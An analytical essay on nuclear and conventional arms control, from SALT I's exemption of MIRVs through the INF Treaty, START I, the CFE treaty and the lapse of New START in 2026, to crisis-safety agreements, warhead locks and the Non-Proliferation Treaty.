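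SALT I required the United States to give up little, because it had stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967. Nixon privately shared some of his critics' doubts about the deal, but Congress was reluctant to pay for new weapons and the Soviet Union was still building up its forces. He also had to win over the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Melvin Laird considered further improvements to American forces essential. The administration pressed ahead with a new submarine missile, a new bomber and studies for a new land-based missile. Senator Stuart Symington complained in early 1972 that the talks were being used to "sandbag the Congress" into more arms spending.

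### The warheads that SALT I did not count

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. SALT I limited launchers but not MIRVs, so each side could add thousands of warheads without violating the agreement.

The United States had 1,710 launchers for long-range missiles throughout the 1970s. It put Minuteman III missiles, which carried three warheads each, in 550 silos, and Poseidon missiles, which usually carried about ten each, on 31 submarines with 16 tubes apiece.

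| American missiles, late 1970s | Launchers | Warheads per missile | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon | 496 | About 10 | About 4,960 |
| Older missiles | 664 | 1 (counted by targets) | 664 |
| Total | 1,710 | | About 7,270 |

With one warhead per missile, the same launchers could have hit only 1,710 targets. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in the mid-1970s. By September 1990 it had about 9,400 warheads on its long-range missiles.

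MIRVs were left out partly because limits on them would have been hard to verify. Satellite photographs can show a silo but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. But new warheads need flight tests, which the other side can follow with radar and other sensors from outside the country. So a ban on flight tests might have worked without inspections if the two sides had agreed to it early enough.

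The American and Soviet proposals in 1970 suggest that neither government was looking very hard for a compromise. The United States had been testing MIRVs since August 1968 and was about to deploy them. It offered to ban both testing and deployment, but only with on-site inspections, which it had good reason to expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union had not tested any MIRVs, and it offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up on the technology.

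The United States originally wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but it kept deploying them after the ABM Treaty removed most of that need. MIRVs also let it cover more Soviet targets. According to Cameron, the administration used the lead in warheads it expected from MIRVs to answer complaints that SALT I let the Soviet Union have more launchers. Officials also counted on the lead to reassure allies, even if it would make little difference in a war.

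MIRVs are the strongest evidence for a modified version of the low-value argument, in which rivals can limit central weapons but exempt the improvements they most want. Exempting MIRVs also made the treaty worse by Schelling's standard, because both sides remained free to build weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. In 1974, when the Soviet Union was already testing its own MIRVs, Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with them would be like.

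SALT II, completed in 1979, limited MIRVs only loosely. It allowed each side 1,200 missiles with multiple warheads, more than the 1,046 the United States had or the 752 the Soviet Union had. It also capped the warheads on each missile at roughly the largest number either side had already tested. The treaty's overall limits were more demanding, and would have required the Soviet Union to scrap about 250 of its 2,504 launchers and bombers. But the Soviet Union could have scrapped the oldest ones, and the treaty never came into force.

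### The cuts in START I

START I, signed on 31 July 1991, was the first treaty to require deep cuts in long-range nuclear forces. Under its counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. Each had to cut its total by more than 40 per cent, to 6,000. The Soviet Union also had to halve its force of 308 SS-18s, very large missiles that carried ten warheads each and posed the greatest threat to American silos.

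The superpowers agreed on the treaty's main limits while they were still rivals. Reagan and Gorbachev accepted limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, and the cut in heavy missiles was settled by the end of 1987. Soviet troops were then still fighting in Afghanistan, and the Warsaw Pact was intact. Much of the delay came from disputes over missile defence, because until September 1989 Moscow made a treaty conditional on limits to Reagan's plans for defences in space. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994.

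These dates make START I a more serious problem for the strong form than its signing in 1991 suggests. Two governments that were still preparing for war with each other accepted, at least in outline, a large cut in the weapons central to their war plans. Relations were improving by 1986, but the two countries still needed to deter each other.

A defender can reply that the superpowers gave up only what they could spare. Six thousand warheads were still enough to destroy the other country, and the real totals were higher because a bomber carrying many bombs counted as one warhead. Nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines were covered by separate political declarations, not by the treaty. Both sides also kept modernising their remaining forces. The defence seems right for many of the older weapons but is less persuasive for the SS-18s, although new mobile missiles could partly replace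 them.

The superpowers returned to the issue of MIRVs only after the Cold War. In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have removed MIRVs from all land-based missiles. The treaty never came into force, and Russia renounced it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

According to Perkovich, the American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet, later Russian, stockpile from about 40,000, to roughly 4,000 each. Treaties don't account for all of this decline. START I limited deployed long-range forces, so many of the cuts to shorter-range and stored weapons came from decisions each government made on its own once it felt less threatened.

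### Tanks and artillery in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe required cuts in the weapons that a large invasion would need. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. By the end of 1995 the treaty's members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

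The treaty's equal limits required much larger reductions from the Soviet Union and its allies than from NATO. In the late 1980s, both alliances published counts of more than 50,000 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe. NATO counted about 16,000 tanks of its own, while the Warsaw Pact put NATO's total at about 31,000.

Soviet officers behaved as though they valued the weapons they were losing. Before the signing, the army moved more than 50,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It also tried to exempt several units by reassigning them to coastal defence and the navy. Western states delayed ratification over this until Moscow backed down in 1991.

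Many officers had opposed inspections too. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, warned that foreign visitors to Soviet units in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the units' weakness and disorganisation. Oleg Grinevsky, a Soviet negotiator, answered that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leaders outvoted Akhromeev.

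The treaty limited weapons that had been central to Soviet plans for decades, but it is weaker evidence against the strong form than START I is. Gorbachev had already announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. By the time the two alliances signed, most of the region's communist governments had fallen, Germany had reunified, and Soviet troops were leaving Hungary and Czechoslovakia. A plan to advance through Germany made little sense once East Germany had joined NATO's side. The tanks had lost much of their purpose for political reasons, so the low-value argument fits the treaty only if it treats the end of the rivalry as the reason their value fell. Gray's claim that agreement becomes easy once hostility fades explains the treaty more directly.

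Still, unlike a withdrawal of forces alone, the treaty required Moscow to destroy weapons it could otherwise have stored west of the Urals, and it let inspectors confirm what remained. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally left the treaty in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO members then suspended the treaty as well.

### New START and the end of binding limits

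New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty lapsed without an American response, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy. Hours later Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and proposed that experts work on a new one. The following week, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to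 limits of expired nuclear treaty*. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months.

No negotiations on a replacement had begun by December 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no timetable, and their statement contained no steps towards limits.

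The low-value argument doesn't easily explain why the United States and Russia had a treaty in 2010 and none in 2026, since nuclear weapons were central to both countries throughout. Verification doesn't easily explain it either, since satellites had not become worse at counting silos. Relations had collapsed over Ukraine, which fits the political explanation. But the value of extra warheads may also have risen for the United States. China is expanding its arsenal quickly, and Perkovich describes an American view that the United States must be able to deter China and Russia at the same time, which makes a limit designed for one rival less attractive.

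Trump's remarks show that a leader can find it hard to give up weapons even when he doubts they are needed. On the morning of the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that China would want the United States to cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up. He said "You only need about ten," but called such a cut "a hard thing to do for me" (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

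*The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) suggests a more modest step. The three countries would each promise to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. All three are already under that limit, so none would have to cut anything, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. As with SALT I, warheads would remain unlimited.

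## The 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty eliminated all the missiles it covered, whereas the agreements on long-range missiles let both superpowers keep thousands. Reagan and Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, when the Warsaw Pact was still intact. It permanently banned both nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). If those missiles were militarily important, low military value was not a strict precondition for cooperation.

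### What each side feared

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, which could strike most Western European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory. Older Soviet missiles had threatened the same cities for years, but they were inaccurate, slow to prepare and hard to hide. The SS-20 carried three accurate warheads on a mobile launcher. Its range of 5,000 km was just below the threshold at which SALT II would have counted it as intercontinental. It could also reach China, Japan and South Korea.

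The American government was not very worried, because it could already answer an SS-20 attack with its long-range missiles. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history by four former American officials, traces the alarm over the missile to the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who warned in 1977 that the superpowers were about to agree on equality in long-range weapons while the Soviet lead in Europe grew. NATO responded in December 1979 with a "dual-track" decision, offering to negotiate while it prepared to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe.

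The United States had nothing like the SS-20 and no plans for one, so it adapted two other weapons. It extended the range of an army missile, the Pershing, to about 1,800 km and planned to put 108 of the new Pershing IIs in West Germany. It also mounted the navy's Tomahawk cruise missile on a mobile ground launcher. NATO planned to spread 464 of these missiles over several countries, partly because West Germany did not want to be the only host. The cruise missile flew farther than the Pershing II and was hard to intercept, but was much slower.

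Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II most. In October 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, called the new American missiles a means for a "decapitation strike", and Gorbachev later described the Pershing II as "a gun to our temple". They thought it could fly 2,500 km and reach Moscow. Both men gave its flight time as five or six minutes, though the general in charge of Soviet missile defences put it at 10 to 12.

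Chekov (2024) considers this fear excessive in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*. The Pershing II had a range of 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from southern West Germany, and it had technical problems in half of its 18 test launches. The United States published the true range in the early 1980s, but Soviet diplomats reportedly did not believe that the Americans would build a missile that fell just short of Moscow. The diplomats may have been wrong, but their disbelief is good evidence of how valuable the Soviet side thought the weapon was to the Americans.

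### From the zero option to the treaty

Shortly before talks opened in November 1981, Reagan announced what became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its planned missile deployment in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Moscow would have had to scrap hundreds of existing missiles to prevent a deployment that had not yet begun. Most analysts thought the proposal had no chance, and some of its supporters in Washington seem to have liked it for that reason.

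In the summer of 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods. It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe, with 300 warheads for the Americans and 225 for the Soviet Union, but required the United States to give up the Pershing II. The Pentagon objected to losing its ballistic missile while the Soviet Union kept its own, and Moscow did not support the deal either.

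Soviet leaders apparently hoped that the large anti-nuclear protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment without a treaty. But on 22 November 1983 the West German parliament voted to accept the Pershing IIs, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. Over the next two and a half years, he gave up nearly every condition Moscow had set.

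| Soviet condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No new American missiles in Europe | Met by the treaty |
| Compensation for British and French nuclear weapons | Gorbachev dropped it in October 1985 |
| Simultaneous agreement on long-range weapons and missile defence | The Politburo dropped it in February 1987 |
| Exclusion of the SS-23, a new missile with a declared range of 400 km | Gorbachev dropped it in April 1987 |
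| Retention of some SS-20s in Asia | Gorbachev dropped it in July 1987 |
| Limits on nuclear-capable aircraft | Left out of the treaty |

The Soviet side won one late concession. In August 1987 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed to scrap his country's 72 older Pershing IA missiles, which the treaty did not formally cover.

The final totals were very unequal. The table combines figures from the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, with an SS-20 count from an inspection history held by the Federation of American Scientists.

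| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | Soviet Union | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889: 654 SS-20s and 235 others | 677: Pershing IIs and cruise missiles | 1,566 |
| Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | 957: 718 SS-12s and 239 SS-23s | 169: Pershing IAs | 1,126 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 | 2,692 |

The imbalance in deployed missiles was smaller. Chekov notes that the Soviet Union kept large reserves for wartime, and nearly two-thirds of the missiles it destroyed were not deployed.

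### The case that the missiles mattered

General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces until June 1987, thought the American missiles were indispensable. NATO's strategy relied on threatening to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, in steps if necessary, and the Pershing II could hit targets in the Soviet Union quickly and accurately. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Maintaining credible deterrence in Europe*, published in April 1987, Rogers explained why he thought NATO's other weapons were poor substitutes:

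- Aircraft would suffer heavy losses, and NATO also needed them to stop Soviet tanks. Even with refuelling, the F-111 bomber could reach only the three westernmost Soviet military districts.
- Cruise missiles were too slow to hit targets such as mobile missiles before they moved.
- Soviet commanders could not tell a submarine missile fired for NATO from the start of an all-out American attack, so using one might provoke the full-scale nuclear war that NATO hoped to avoid.

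Others besides Rogers wanted to keep some of the missiles. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, argued for keeping conventional versions until Reagan overruled him. The Pentagon also proposed shortening the range of the Pershing IIs and giving them to West Germany.

On the Soviet side, the best evidence is the army's anger over the SS-23. This was a modern, highly mobile missile that had only recently entered service, and its declared range put it outside the treaty. US Secretary of State George Shultz told Gorbachev in April 1987 that the United States would deploy similar missiles unless the treaty covered the SS-23. Gorbachev agreed to include it without the approval of his defence minister or of Marshal Akhromeev of the General Staff.

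Savranskaya and Blanton found in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Akhromeev was kept out of the room until the conversation had moved on to other weapons. Press coverage then gave the impression that he had been there all along. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. When other officers tried to reopen the SS-23 question, the leadership threatened them with party discipline.

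### The case that both sides could spare them

The missiles carried 1,939 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. Under START I's counting rules, the superpowers had more than ten times as many on long-range missiles and bombers in 1990, and they also had thousands of short-range weapons. Stars and Stripes' *Rogers wants tactical nuke upgrade* (1987) reported that Rogers himself said the West would keep 4,600 nuclear weapons in Europe.

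Other weapons could hit most of the same targets. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders could accept the loss of the SS-20 because a long-range force able to deter the United States could also deter Britain, France and China. The treaty also did not cover cruise missiles on ships and aircraft. In January 1991 the United States had about 2,050 such missiles with nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 950, according to figures Chekov cites.

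The SS-20's place in Soviet war plans is also doubtful. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 concluded that nuclear war in Europe would ruin the Soviet army's own offensive. Soviet doctrine called for advances of 150 km a day, but the studies found that troops could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most would die of radiation poisoning. The Soviet army had more tanks than its enemy, so it had good reason to want both sides' nuclear weapons out of Europe. Akhromeev had this partly in mind when his staff drafted a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons, which Gorbachev published in January 1986.

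The money spent on the SS-20 is weaker evidence of its value than it seems. Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet arms official, later said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries decided to deploy it without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. The treaty also saved little money. A Soviet general put the savings at just over $80 million when he and Akhromeev endorsed the treaty before a parliamentary panel, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says*.

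American commanders disagreed about the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty* reported that Rogers's successor, General John Galvin, told the Senate he could still deter a Soviet attack under the treaty. Rogers had retired and could speak more freely than Galvin, a serving officer defending his president's policy. But Rogers had also spent years arguing for these missiles.

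The five indicators therefore conflict. The number of missiles deployed and the resistance of senior officers suggest that the missiles were important, but the available substitutes suggest that both sides could manage without them. Spending is weak evidence either way. The American missiles had a clearer purpose in war plans than the Soviet ones did.

The low-value argument explains the loss of the SS-20 fairly well, since that missile added little to what Soviet long-range missiles could already do. It explains less well the loss of the SS-23, which Soviet generals badly wanted to keep, and of the Pershing II, which had no close substitute. The Pershing II also had great bargaining value. It helped persuade Moscow to destroy 654 SS-20s only because Soviet leaders thought it was dangerous. Neither side's basic ability to deter an attack depended on the class as a whole, but the two sides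 did not both think these weapons were of little use, which counts against the strong form of the argument.

### From "anytime, anywhere" to the factory gate

Satellites could not track mobile launchers that moved at night, so the United States at first called for inspections "anytime, anywhere", with access to almost any site where the missiles might be stored or made.

American officials lost their enthusiasm for on-site inspections when they considered that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights as American ones. The Soviets might learn about stealth technology, radar or manufacturing methods. Critics called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether, according to Coe and Vaynman.

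The treaty limited inspectors mainly to declared sites. They could check each side's list of missiles, watch their destruction and return at short notice. Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one factory. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in Russia, where the Soviet Union had made the SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage, so an SS-20 could have left the plant disguised as an SS-25.

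Opening every container would have exposed the design of a legal missile, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the missile's second stage through the closed container. The second stage differed between the legal missile and the banned one. The Soviet Union demanded equal treatment and sent inspectors to a plant in Magna, Utah, although there was no comparable problem there. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were a few centimetres larger than the rules permitted.

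Coe and Vaynman argue that these limited inspections made the treaty possible. In their account, the talks of 1981–83 failed because the transparency–security trade-off looked severe, and those of 1985–87 succeeded because both governments came to see it as mild. The factory problem shows that inspection mattered. Bohlen and colleagues agree that the treaty would have failed if the negotiators had not solved that problem, and talks on verification continued almost until the signing.

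But there is little sign that disputes over inspection caused the earlier talks to fail. The American draft treaty of February 1982 called for strict verification without specifying any measures, and the two sides were still arguing about which weapons to cover. Soviet negotiators walked out because the American missiles had arrived. The Soviet side disclosed the problem at Votkinsk only in the last weeks of the 1987 talks, after Gorbachev had agreed to destroy all the missiles. The new inspection methods therefore helped complete the agreement, but they do not explain why he wanted it.

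Gorbachev's wider aims also seem to have shaped his attitude to inspection. In April 1987 he offered Shultz more access than the United States would accept, including inspections inside factories. Bohlen and colleagues remember Soviet negotiators resisting American proposals and trying to make them less intrusive. Both accounts may be right, since a leader can make a sweeping offer that his negotiators try to narrow. Coe and Vaynman think some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs.

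### Why Moscow accepted unequal cuts

Gorbachev wanted to free the Soviet economy from the arms race and thought his domestic reforms needed better relations with the West. He also hoped to sign a treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles, mainly because of American politics. Yakovlev thought Reagan was weak and had less than two years left, so Moscow needed to make a dramatic offer to get any agreement. The Politburo accepted his proposal the next day.

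These aims explain the unequal cuts better than inspection. With a good scanner, the Soviet Union could verify that the Americans were complying, but that gave it no reason to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States or to leave the American lead in sea- and air-launched missiles alone. Bohlen and colleagues doubt that Gorbachev's predecessors would have made the same concessions.

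Military pressure also mattered. Bohlen and colleagues think the talks would have gone differently without the American deployment, because Soviet leaders eventually preferred giving up all their own intermediate-range missiles to facing the Pershing II. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, despite its anger about the shorter-range missiles. That preference fits Schelling's argument about shared danger.

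### Russia, China and the end of the treaty

Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, and within a few years Russian officials were publicly complaining about the treaty. In February 2007 Putin pointed out that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel all had missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building. His defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, called the decision to scrap such missiles "the gravest mistake" and said they would be "quite useful for us". Some analysts thought these complaints were really meant to pressure Europe over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic.

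By December 2017 the United States was accusing Russia of deploying a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, according to a Brookings event announcement. Trump said in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

China was never a party to the treaty. During the negotiations, it opposed including British and French weapons because it feared its own would be next, and it pressed the superpowers to ban their missiles in Asia as well as Europe. The treaty met both demands. China then made ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges the backbone of its missile force, while the treaty prevented the United States and Russia from having any.

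This made the missiles more valuable to the United States. In 2011 two former American officials, John Bolton and Paula DeSutter, argued that the United States should leave the treaty unless at least China, Iran and North Korea joined. Bolton was Trump's national security adviser when the withdrawal began. Chekov points out that American missiles in Japan or South Korea could threaten Chinese nuclear forces and their command systems, whereas Chinese missiles of this class could reach only Alaska and American territories overseas. Rising military value therefore plausibly helps explain the American withdrawal.

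It is harder to say how much this explains Russia's behaviour. Ivanov's remarks show that at least one senior official wanted the missiles back. But in 2012 Bohlen and colleagues thought Russia had no real need for them, because it had hundreds of other short-range nuclear weapons and could use air- and sea-launched missiles for the same tasks. If the American charge is correct, they underestimated how much Moscow wanted a ground-launched version. Deploying the missile secretly would also have had an advantage over leaving the treaty openly, because the United States would have remained bound.

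Both countries had substitutes in 2019, as they had in 1987, so changes in military value are unlikely to fully explain the treaty's end. Relations had become much worse since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and neither government had a leader who saw the treaty as a step towards something larger. Steven Pifer, one of the officials who wrote the 2012 history, argued in *RIP INF* that Trump did not have to withdraw.

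The low-value argument better explains why no other country joined. Putin proposed a worldwide ban in October 2007, and the United States initially supported the idea. Bohlen and colleagues counted at least ten other states that would have had to take part. None offered to give up its missiles, probably because most lacked longer-range weapons to rely on instead.

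## Safety measures and non-proliferation: cooperation that left arsenals intact

The superpowers also cooperated on nuclear weapons without giving any up. From 1963 they agreed on ways to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a war, and in 1968 they signed a treaty to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

A weapon's military value affects arms limits, safety measures and non-proliferation agreements differently. The more useful a weapon is, the more its owner gives up by limiting it. A safety measure changes how a state guards or handles a weapon but not how many it has, so the burden depends mainly on what the measure requires. Agreements to deny a weapon to third parties are more attractive when the weapon is more powerful.

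### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. Each took responsibility for the equipment on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step".

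The hotline, which was never a telephone line, began as a teletype connection, gained fax machines in 1988 and has carried e-mail since 2008, according to Electrospaces. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* adds that a 1971 update provided two satellite circuits.

*In Case of Emergency the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50* dates the hotline's first official use in a crisis to the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when President Johnson told the Soviet premier about American military movements in the region. Nixon and Brezhnev used it during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. In October 2016 President Obama used it to warn Putin against hacking the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. It is hard to show that any of these messages prevented a war, because the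 two governments also had embassies and other ways to talk.

In September 1971 the superpowers signed a second agreement, on nuclear accidents, which their SALT negotiators had worked out alongside the talks on missiles. The text is in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. Each side promised to:

- maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and improve them "as it deems necessary"
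- tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and try to make its own weapon harmless
- tell the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that might create such a risk
- give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction

The agreement did not provide for inspections, and each government judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) notes that this and other early agreements required advance notice of only some long-range missile launches. An agreement signed at the 1988 Moscow summit extended the requirement to all of them.

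Little is known about how often either side used the accidents agreement. In 1979 and 1980, American warning systems produced several false alarms, including reports of more than a thousand incoming missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. After a false alarm in November 1979, Brezhnev complained to President Carter in a letter, apparently because he had learned of it from the press. The agreement did not clearly cover a computer fault in a country's own warning system, though such a fault might have led to war by mistake.

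### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes collided, and each side's aircraft flew mock attacks on the other's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when spying on its ships. Crews could not simulate attacks, shine lights at a ship's bridge or perform aerobatics overhead. Each side was to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review them. In 1973 they extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

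There is better evidence that this agreement changed behaviour than that the hotline did. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, reports that incidents fell substantially in the first decade. The annual meetings also let each navy raise complaints. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". The Americans changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet navy objected.

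The agreement also survived periods of hostility. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations around one ship, the *Harlan County*. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow in May, though it declined the usual sightseeing. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment ended.

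The Soviet navy may have had its own reasons for wanting the agreement to last. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued direct dealings with the US Navy because they set it apart from the other Soviet services. That would help explain why it was so conciliatory at the 1984 review.

*Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* records that the United States insisted on leaving rules for submarines operating against other submarines out of the agreement. Such rules might have hampered American efforts to follow Soviet missile submarines, whereas a ban on buzzing warships required neither navy to give up much.

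### Locks on nuclear warheads

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by a higher authority. The first ones were electromechanical combination locks. Later designs sit deep inside the warhead and disable it after too many wrong codes.

The United States developed the locks partly because it had stationed nuclear weapons with its European allies. A congressional committee that inspected bases there in 1960 found that American control over some of the weapons was dangerously weak. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. But the government did not always put safety ahead of readiness, even in its own forces. The navy's missile submarines went without locks throughout the Cold War because the navy feared that a crew might not receive the code in time.

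Some American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the new devices in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He explained the idea but not the engineering. The Soviet Union later installed its own locks, though it is unclear how much the American example contributed.

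In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (European Journal of International Relations, 2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States helped some nuclear powers in this way but not others. He compares four cases: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s, and Pakistan around the turn of the century. He traces how American officials reached each decision and compares his explanation with ones based on political relations.

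Ding argues that whether governments share a safety technology depends on how complex it is. A government can pass on a simple safety idea in a speech, because a competent rival can work out the rest. Complex systems also require tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that engineers learn by working together and cannot easily write down. Sharing it requires close contact between the two sides' scientists, who may reveal how the weapons are designed or how to defeat their locks. Governments therefore tend to share complex systems only when their scientists have already built enough trust.

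The early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough for the United States to share the idea with the Soviet Union when relations were very hostile. By the 1990s the technology was much more complex. American and Russian weapons laboratories began exchanging visits in 1992 and worked together extensively on protecting nuclear weapons and materials. Chinese and American laboratories also began to cooperate, but accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs ended the programme before it reached anything so sensitive. Pakistan received simpler help with guarding its weapons but not the advanced locks.

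These cases suggest that friendly relations alone do not determine whether a country gets help. Pakistan did not get the locks even as an American partner after September 2001, whereas the Soviet Union learned about them while it was America's main enemy. But the Chinese case shows that politics also affects whether scientists can build trust. Four cases can't fully separate the two influences, and in all of them the United States decided whether to help. In Pakistan's case, some officials also thought that supplying locks might violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power and forbids members to help such states acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistanis worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

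Ding's explanation closely resembles the transparency–security trade-off, applied to sharing safety technology instead of admitting inspectors.

### Keeping the bomb from other countries

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals but must not help others acquire the bomb. The other members promise not to acquire it and accept international inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

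Scholars have usually explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, which most countries joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines the two explanations in a game-theoretic model. In the model, the superpowers have to coerce a few determined states, but they can manage this only if most others forgo nuclear weapons voluntarily.

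Suppose that stopping the spread of the bomb justifies 25 units of effort from each superpower, that 30 other states could build one, and that coercing a state takes 2 units. Coercing all 30 would take 60 units, or 30 from each superpower, which is more than the result justifies. If 26 states comply willingly, coercing the other four takes only 8 units, or 4 from each. These illustrative figures show why neither a pure bargain nor a pure cartel would be enough.

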